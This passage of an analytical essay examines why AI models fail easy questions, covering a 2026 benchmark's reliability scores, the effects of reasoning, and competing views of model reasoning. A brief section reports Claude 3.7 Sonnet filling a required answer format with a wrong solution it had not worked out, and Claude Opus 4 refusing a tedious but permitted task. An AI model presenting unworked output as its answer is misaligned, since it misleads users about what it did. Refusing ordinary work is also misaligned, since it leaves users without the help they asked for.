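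The researchers kept a variant only if at least one of seven models got it wrong at least once. They could write enough such variants for 315 of the seeds. Four people then answered each seed using only pen and paper, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three of the four solved its seed, which removed 64 families. In a final check, they removed another 115 because the question was ambiguous, the reference answer was wrong or a variant changed the task.

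To slow contamination, Google has published only 112 of the prompts. It is also running a public contest until 15 December for everyday questions that current models get wrong, as Rojas reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026).

### Right once and right every time

Each model answered every prompt six times, without tools. If c of the six answers are correct, the three main scores for that prompt are

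pass@1 = c/6

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4)/C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so C(6, 4) is 15. Pass@1 is the chance that one answer picked at random from the six is correct. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four is correct, and pass^4 is the chance that all four are.

| Correct answers out of six | pass@1 (%) | pass@4 (%) | pass^4 (%) |
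|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 83 | 100 | 33 |
| 4 | 67 | 100 | 7 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 17 | 67 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kelly and colleagues score a whole family by multiplying the pass^4 scores of its four prompts, so the family score requires 16 correct answers, four to each prompt. One mistake among a family's 24 answers lowers its score from 100% to 33%.

The study covered 18 current models. The table shows the top five and three others, each at the highest reasoning setting tested:

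| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@4 (%) | pass^4 (%) | Family score, all 16 right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
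| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The top five models get 96% to 98% of single answers right, and their family scores average 85.8%. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, the probability of getting four answers in a row right would be 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89, and for 16 in a row it would be 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61. The actual average is much closer to the figure for four answers, although the score requires 16.

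This is because a leading model usually gets a particular prompt either right every time or wrong every time, so asking again adds few new errors. The top five's average pass^4 for a single prompt is 95.5%, well above the 89% that independent errors would give. Errors are much closer to independent across the four prompts of a family. If they were fully independent, four prompts at 95.5% would give 0.955⁴ ≈ 0.83, slightly below the actual 85.8%.

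GPT-6.2 Astra, the extreme case, gave about 73 wrong answers out of 3,264. Judging by its scores, nearly all of them came from about 11 prompts that it got wrong almost every time. Those prompts were spread over about ten families, and in those families it typically failed one prompt and solved the other three.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. Their evidence is that, in almost every family, a model gets at least one of 16 answers right. But that right answer can come from a different prompt than the wrong ones. A model that always solves three prompts and never solves the fourth would pass this test without any evidence that it can solve the fourth. GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining failures look more like specific things it can't do than occasional slips. The conclusion better fits weaker models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which solved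 83.6% of prompts at least once in four tries but only 52.6% all four times.

Flawed questions may also explain some of the persistent failures. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three prompts produced only 11 wrong answers in total. A flawed question would produce the same pattern, with good models repeatedly giving the same "wrong" answer. The researchers had checked this family by hand and found the wording clear, but their final check had rejected 115 of 251 families, so a few flawed questions may well remain.

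### What the choice of questions does to the scores

A prompt entered the test only if some model had failed it, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on simple questions in general. But even a question that models rarely get wrong had a good chance of getting in. If all five models on the first panel answer a question correctly 95% of the time, and each gets four tries, the chance of at least one error in the 20 answers is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

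None of the 18 models in the main results was on the panels that chose the questions, and 16 came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts. This makes the comparison fairer than scoring models on their own past mistakes. Some bias remains, because a new model may share its predecessor's weaknesses and because the researchers usually dropped the variant that models found easiest when they cut each family from four variants to three.

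The people's score has the opposite bias, because the researchers kept only seeds that at least three of the four people solved. A single person was right 80.3% of the time on all 315 candidate seeds and 90.8% of the time on the 136 seeds in the final test. Even so, twelve of the 18 models had a pass@1 above 90.8%.

Kelly and colleagues didn't measure how reliably people solve whole families of four prompts. Someone who gets each prompt right 90.8% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right on one try about 68% of the time. The leading models may therefore already be more reliable than an unaided person on this test, though people can make different mistakes from models. For example, three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened.

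People and models also did badly on different skills. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. They did well on counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest skills. Across 19 skills, the correlation between people's and models' accuracy was −0.64. The comparison is rough because the people's figures cover all the candidate seeds, while the models' figures cover only the final ones.

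### How much better are newer models?

The prompts were new and unpublished when the models answered them, so the test is a good way to find out whether progress extends beyond known questions. The panel models' scores are too low for a fair comparison, since their own errors helped choose the prompts. These models weren't on a panel:

| Model line | Earlier version, family score (%) | Later version, family score (%) |
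|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | GPT-5.6: 54.2 | GPT-6.2: 86.9 |
| GPT Terra | GPT-5.6: 39.0 | GPT-6.1: 76.4 |
| Claude Fable | 5.1: 49.7 | 5.2: 73.7 |
| Claude Opus | 5: 47.3 | 5.5: 63.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 5: 32.9 | 5.5: 67.6 |

Leaked questions can't explain these gains, and neither can tools, since the models had no tools. Longer reasoning doesn't explain all of the gains either. GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 15 reasoning tokens per answer at its low setting and had a family score of 68.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,653 tokens at its highest setting and scored 54.2%. The newer model must have improved more generally at some of these tasks, though training on similar questions may have contributed.

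Some of the points lost in these scores come from blocked answers rather than wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5's safety filters blocked 1.6% of its answers, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

### Reasoning helps more with text than with pictures

Among simple tasks, reasoning modes in 2025 helped a lot with long sums but not always with trivialised puzzles. Kelly and colleagues' results allow a comparison of the effect across tasks and model generations. The table gives family scores at low and at the highest reasoning effort for two groups of tasks. The first group has 40 families, mostly text, about arithmetic, sorting, editing strings and following rules. The second has 51 families about pictures.

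| Model | Arithmetic and rules, low (%) | Arithmetic and rules, highest (%) | Pictures, low (%) | Pictures, highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.6 | 66.9 | 17.7 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56.5 | 69.6 | 30.5 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 44.7 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 | 97.5 | 66.8 | 69.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9 | 85.3 | 35.9 | 55.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7 | 92.5 | 75.4 | 73.9 |
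| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 90.2 |

Extra reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42 points on arithmetic and rules but by only 3 on pictures. Across the 18 models, the average gain was 28.5 points on prompts that forbid or require something unusual in the answer, and 1.9 points on counting objects. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was an exception, gaining about 20 points on pictures.

Across the three Flash models, the two kinds of failure seem to be declining in different ways. On pictures, the score at low effort rose from 17.7% to 43.0%, and more reasoning did not raise scores, so the improvement must have come from the models themselves. On arithmetic and rules, the score at low effort shows no clear trend, while the score at the highest effort rose by about ten points. Each group contains only a few dozen families, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

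Some models still depend heavily on written steps. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 2.2% on the arithmetic and rules family with no reasoning and 69.6% at high effort. Reasoning works around the weakness here without removing it. That is enough for most users, but the failure could return when an app turns reasoning off to save time or money.

The amount of reasoning at the "low" setting varies by model. GPT-6 Astra seems to need little extra reasoning, but it already used an average of 65 tokens at low effort, compared with 14 for GPT-6.2 Astra. This may be why the newer model looks worse on text at that setting.

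### What the models still get wrong

Kelly and colleagues had another model, Claude Fable 5.2, sort the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 73% of them to visual perception, including 31% to misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% to miscounting objects. A second model attributed 72% to visual perception. In 40% of the cases, the answer was off by only one or had only one wrong element.

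Most of the errors were visual partly because 58% of the prompts include pictures. Still, the error rate was at least about twice as high on prompts with pictures as on those without. The 73% share of visual errors also reflects weaker models more than leading ones, because the two lowest-scoring models gave a third of all the wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score was 90.2% on pictures and 88.9% on reasoning and language, so pictures were no longer clearly its weak point.

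Earlier in the year, other tests using pictures showed a large gap between models and people. The best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Models also still sometimes answer the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. In 8% of the wrong answers to Humanity's First Exam, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered one or accepted a false premise. These were less than 1% of all answers, but few of the prompts resemble a famous puzzle, so the figure doesn't measure how often altered puzzles mislead models.

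A drawing game from September 2026 shows the habit more clearly. In Huxiu's *1350张图后 GPT-6 Astra险胜* (2026), nine models each wrote code to draw 150 words and phrases, and other models guessed what the pictures showed. Models scored between 70 and 87 on ordinary words but no higher than 34 on phrases that reverse expectations. Most guesses at a mouse chasing a cat were wrong, and when a drawing was slightly unclear, the guessers fell back on the usual situation. No people guessed, so some drawings may have been too poor for anyone to recognise.

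## What do the failures show about how models and people think?

A model that mistakes a drawing of a mouse chasing a cat for one of a cat chasing a mouse has defaulted to the more familiar scene. People who study such errors disagree mainly about what a model's wrong answers to easy questions imply about its right answers to hard ones. Some say that models recall answers instead of reasoning, and others that models can reason but don't always do so. A third group thinks models have different strengths from people, and a fourth thinks people make similar mistakes, so the failures prove little.

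### Recall instead of reasoning

In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus traces his version of the argument to 1998. He says neural networks generalise within their training distribution, the range of examples they learned from, but tend to break down outside it. In his 1999 experiment, seven-month-old infants extrapolated in a way that the standard networks of the time could not. In June 2025 he applied the argument to the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never solved the puzzle with eight disks, although code for it is freely available online.

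The argument is strongest when wrong answers to trivialised puzzles reproduce the original solution, as many did. A model that merely reasoned badly would make all sorts of mistakes. Malek and colleagues conclude that models "mimic training data rather than performing true reasoning".

Their paper also contains the best evidence against so broad a conclusion. Every model did better when the same logic appeared in a new setting, so the paper states that the failures did not come from an inability to reason about easy problems. A model that could only recall solutions would not have improved when the puzzle was about football fans instead of chameleons, unless it had memorised a puzzle about football fans too. The results better fit the narrower claim that models sometimes recall a solution instead of doing reasoning they are capable of.

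### An ability that models don't always use

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, defend this narrower claim. Researchers readily accept that a right answer can hide a lack of competence, they complain, but seldom consider that a wrong answer can hide its presence. They describe three things that can hide it:

- **Extra demands.** Models often judge grammar better when researchers compare the probabilities of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when they ask which sentence is better.
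- **Too little computation.** One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few internal steps and "glow sticks" after more.
- **Interference.** Some networks learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. Such a network can already contain a general method while memorised sums still spoil its answers to new ones, until further training removes them.

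Interference best matches the failures on the trivialised puzzles, since a model could contain a workable method and still give the remembered solution. But those networks did only arithmetic, so they don't show whether this actually happens in a chatbot.

If every failure can count as interference, no result can show that a model lacks an ability. Millière and Rathkopf therefore set two conditions: the hidden factor must lower performance, and it must be separate from the ability under test. Finding a letter's position in a shuffled alphabet arguably meets both in a test of analogies. Noticing that the boat now holds everyone meets the second less clearly, because reading what a puzzle says is part of solving it.

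### A different profile of abilities

McCoy and colleagues argue that researchers should treat language models as "a distinct type of system" and begin with the problem that shaped them, next-word prediction. They expect it to leave traces in everything a model does, including arithmetic, and compare this to how evolution shapes animals. Clark's nutcracker, which lives on thousands of seeds it buries, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on buried seeds. People get back pain partly because the human spine evolved from one suited to walking on four legs.

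If so, how hard people find a task is the wrong measure of how hard it is for a model. People find counting harder as the number of things grows, but the models were better at counting to 100 than to 59, a smaller number that appears less often in text. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when the prompt gave them as digits, but only 17% when it spelled them out in alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". The capitals would annoy a person, but the multiplication would be the same once they had read the numbers.

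Millière and Rathkopf apply a similar idea to success. If a network adds by a method no person uses, and the method works for any sum, they count it as real competence. A huge table of memorised sums would not qualify, because it has no entry for a new sum. They call the refusal to credit unfamiliar methods "mechanistic chauvinism".

The analysis by McCoy and colleagues leaves out the training that comes after next-word prediction. Reasoning models get a great deal of this training, so the analysis should predict their behavior less accurately as the amount increases. This had partly happened by 2024. Most of the performance gap between common and rare tasks had disappeared in o1, but the model still did better when the correct answer was likely than when it was unlikely.

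### People fail too

In *Beware General Claims about "Generalizable Reasoning Capabilities"*, Lawrence Chan (2025) replies to Marcus and to the Apple paper on the Tower of Hanoi. Chan admits that he almost certainly couldn't write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake, and adds, "By the paper's logic, I lack 'generalizable reasoning.'" The paper's argument must be flawed if it also implies that people can't reason.

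*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related bias, which Buckner named "anthropofabulation" in 2013. Researchers with this bias judge other systems against an inflated picture of human ability. They dismiss a person's mistake as a slip but treat a model's mistake as proof that the model lacks the ability.

Marcus answers that people invented calculators because they are bad at long, tedious problems, and that this weakness doesn't excuse a machine with gigabytes of memory. That is a good reason to demand more of machines, but it bears on whether models are reliable enough to use rather than whether they reason.

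In the riddle experiment, people and models mostly erred in opposite directions. That is a problem for the claim that people and models fail alike, but Chan's argument doesn't depend on that claim. It requires only that people who can reason also fail some easy tasks, whatever form their mistakes take.

Children may be a better comparison than adults. Fascendini and colleagues cite research in which children aged three to seven gradually learned to tell questions that need an inventive answer from those that don't. Children also often over-apply a strategy they have just learned. Language models have read more riddles than any child, but their over-application could likewise be a stage of learning rather than a sign of a fundamentally different kind of mind.

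### From an easy failure to "no reasoning"

Written out in full, the argument that the failures show an absence of reasoning goes like this:

1. The model fails an easy question.
2. Anyone who can solve hard problems by reasoning can also solve easy ones.
3. So the model doesn't solve hard problems by reasoning.
4. Answers that don't come from reasoning come from memory.
5. So the model's successes on hard problems are recall.

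Lines 3 and 5 follow from the others, so the argument depends on three claims: that the model really failed an easy task, that a system that can do hard tasks can also do easy ones, and that memory is the only alternative to reasoning.

Models sometimes fail easy tasks because they don't work through them. When Chan repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full answer would take too many tokens and gave the correct algorithm. It then filled in the required format with a wrong answer it hadn't worked out. Claude Opus 4 called the ten-disk version "extremely tedious and error prone" and refused to do it by hand. But this doesn't explain the failures with eight disks, where the models made mistakes long before the end.

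Chan objects that critics often treat reasoning as something a system either has or lacks. People catch balls without solving differential equations. On his account, a learner may begin by memorising examples, then pick up shallow rules of thumb, and later find deeper rules that apply more widely. The rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues found inside models would fall between memorised examples and those deeper rules.

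In a footnote, Chan also gives what he considers the best evidence for the other side. Models seemed to do much better on a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs when the prompt used one of the puzzle's common names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", instead of "actors and agents". Sometimes the final answer was right although the written reasoning never reached it, which suggests that the answer came from memory.

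The argument depends mainly on the claim that a system with hard abilities will also have easy ones. This sounds obvious because people's abilities usually go together. The claim is most reliable when the easy task is a step in the hard one. Long multiplication involves addition, so a system that can't add isn't doing long multiplication. But pairing off purple and yellow chameleons isn't a step in the proof about remainders, and nobody needs to know how car washes work to prove a theorem. In these cases, the claim is a generalisation from people to a system that learned in a very different way.

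People can draw too broad a conclusion even from a sound result about a weakness. In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer can't compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on", but networks with more layers can compute it easily. Chan asks anyone who claims a fundamental limit to provide a proof or a strong and general pattern of evidence, address what models already do well, and give a reason to expect the limit to survive further research.

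Together, the studies of riddles, hidden constraints and altered pictures show the same kind of error in many settings. In that respect, they are stronger evidence about how models think than the Tower of Hanoi alone. They are weaker in another, because newer models make many of these errors less often.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has been verified by the communities behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and its library Mathlib.

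Claude may have used techniques it had learned from other proofs, as mathematicians do, but it could not have succeeded by recalling a finished proof, because none had been published. The conclusion on line 5 is therefore not true of everything models do.

Two days later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed how much of the work was human. Alpöge guided the process for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it alone. The work also relied on Lean and Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and Marcus notes that medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't lead to much else. The comparison is only partly fair, because Deep Blue could only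 play chess, while Claude models also write software and answer everyday questions.

Marcus is right that checking makes a large difference. Suppose a model gets a difficult step right only one time in ten, but a checker rejects every wrong attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

A model that is unreliable from one attempt to the next can still help to prove a famous theorem, because it can try many times and a checker can reject the wrong attempts. Someone who asks whether to walk to the car wash gets only one answer, and nothing checks it. The proof is therefore weak evidence of the model's everyday judgement.

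In the same month, Claude Fable 5.2 still failed some of the simple questions on Humanity's First Exam. The system that helped with the proof may be a different model, but if it has similar weaknesses, it is a counterexample to the claim that a system that can do hard tasks can also do easy ones. Someone defending the claim would have to credit all the reasoning in the proof to Alpöge.

The proof is also evidence against using failures on easy tasks to predict what models will never do. In 2025 Marcus wrote that systems unable to manage eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi wouldn't "solve physics". The proof doesn't directly contradict him, because the Claude of late 2026 may well manage eight disks, but it shows how quickly such a forecast can go out of date.

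Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, drew a much more alarming lesson, which Mowshowitz quotes. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He and Marcus disagree about how much this matters, but both expect AI to advance most on problems whose answers can be checked. Car wash questions are checkable in the sense that developers can easily mark the answers and train models on them, but the person who asks for advice still can't check it automatically.

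### Is it rational to expect a trick?

Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models in their riddle experiment expected a trick without checking whether the content called for one. They consider the defence that expecting a trick is rational, since almost every question in the training data that looks like a riddle has one. They reply that it doesn't matter whether this is called rational inference or pattern matching, because the models still didn't check the content.

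Bayes' rule shows how far the defence can go:

odds of a trick = odds based on the form × (probability of this content if there is a trick ÷ probability of this content if there isn't)

Suppose 95% of questions in this form have a trick, which makes the odds 19 to 1 in favor of a trick. The question then describes a cowboy who arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday, which needs no explanation. If content this ordinary is 1,000 times less likely in a trick riddle than in a plain question, the odds fall to 19 × 0.001 = 0.019, or about a 2% chance of a trick. These numbers are invented, but a trick would still be likely only if many real riddles contained no puzzle. Expecting a trick at first is reasonable, but it doesn't justify ignoring the rest of the question.

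The reply by Fascendini and colleagues goes slightly too far as well, since the models gave the content too little weight, not none.

The car wash results have the same structure. Bayes' rule adds the evidence to the starting odds when both are on a logarithmic scale, and the purpose of the trip similarly shifted the curves that Li and colleagues measured. The car has to be at the car wash, which should outweigh any expectation based on distance, but for most of the models it didn't.

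### Potemkin understanding

Chan counts a model's ability to explain the Tower of Hanoi as evidence that it understands the puzzle. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues question that kind of evidence in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). In their test, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when they asked it to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When they asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly said no.

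They call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly hid the absence of real ones. The idea rests on the fact that exams work for people because their misunderstandings lead to consistent mistakes. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the misunderstanding.

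In the paper's notation, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept, because the questions rule out every way that people misunderstand it. If models can misunderstand it in other ways, a model could answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. An exam designed for people would then reveal little about the model's understanding.

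To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how well they used the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Published "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong (%) |
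|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28 |
| Write an example under given conditions | 0.40 | 40 |
| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40 |

The first rate reflects the fewest errors but looks the worst because the researchers doubled it, so that a model guessing between "yes" and "no" would score 1.

The study's main weakness is that it didn't test people on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that a person who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. That is convincing for rhymes, but less so for psychology, where the models had to recognise biases in posts from a Reddit forum. Plenty of people can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in someone's story, so a correct definition may not show understanding in people either. The researchers partly addressed this by also requiring correct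 answers to several questions about examples, but the models' later answers were only modestly better.

They also had models judge their own examples, and concluded that the failures reflect "deeper internal incoherence". This fits GPT-4o, which contradicted itself about 32% of the time. It doesn't fit DeepSeek-R1, which contradicted itself only about 2% of the time but still got 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong. Its mistakes must have been mostly consistent, or its answers differed from the graders' for some other reason.

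In a further test, models graded their own answers to questions they had made up. The average rate was 0.62, or about 31% disagreement. The paper presents this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, but the figure also includes ordinary slips. In one example, Claude correctly worked out from a chain of relatives that two people were distant cousins, then marked its own answer as wrong.

 The answer was "third cousins", and a person could easily lose count of the generations too.

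Critics often cite potemkin understanding to support the recall view, but the theory also weakens the argument that models can't reason because they fail easy tasks. If models misunderstand things in ways that people don't, a high score on a human exam doesn't prove that they understand. By the same reasoning, failing a question that people find easy doesn't prove that they can't reason, because the link between easy and hard abilities also comes from observing people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that the result of one test can neither establish an ability nor rule it out.

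### What each view predicts

The four views explain many of the same errors, so the useful experiments are those on which they disagree.

| View | Distinctive prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models recall instead of reasoning | Success disappears when the training data contains no similar solved problem | A model solves a problem that nobody had solved |
| Models don't always use their ability | A model gets a failed question right with more reasoning or less distraction, but no new facts | A model fails a question in every format, however long it reasons |
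| Models have a different profile | Errors depend on how common the text is and how the network works, even where people notice no difference | Models and people find the same questions hard |
| People fail in similar ways | People with as much practice, tested under the same conditions, make the same mistakes | People with that practice still make the opposite mistakes |

Existing results don't all favour one view. The Riemann proof counts against the strong form of the recall view. The few prompts that GPT-6.2 Astra got wrong almost every time count against the idea that models have the ability but use it inconsistently, though nobody has tried those prompts in many other formats. On Humanity's First Exam, models tended to do worse on the skills that people found easier, as the different-profile view predicts. But in the study by Lampinen and colleagues, the same syllogisms tended to be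 hard for models and people.

The prediction about practice has been tested least. People might see tricks in plain questions as often as models do if they had read as many riddles as the models were trained on. If so, much of the apparent difference between people and models would come from their different exposure to riddles.
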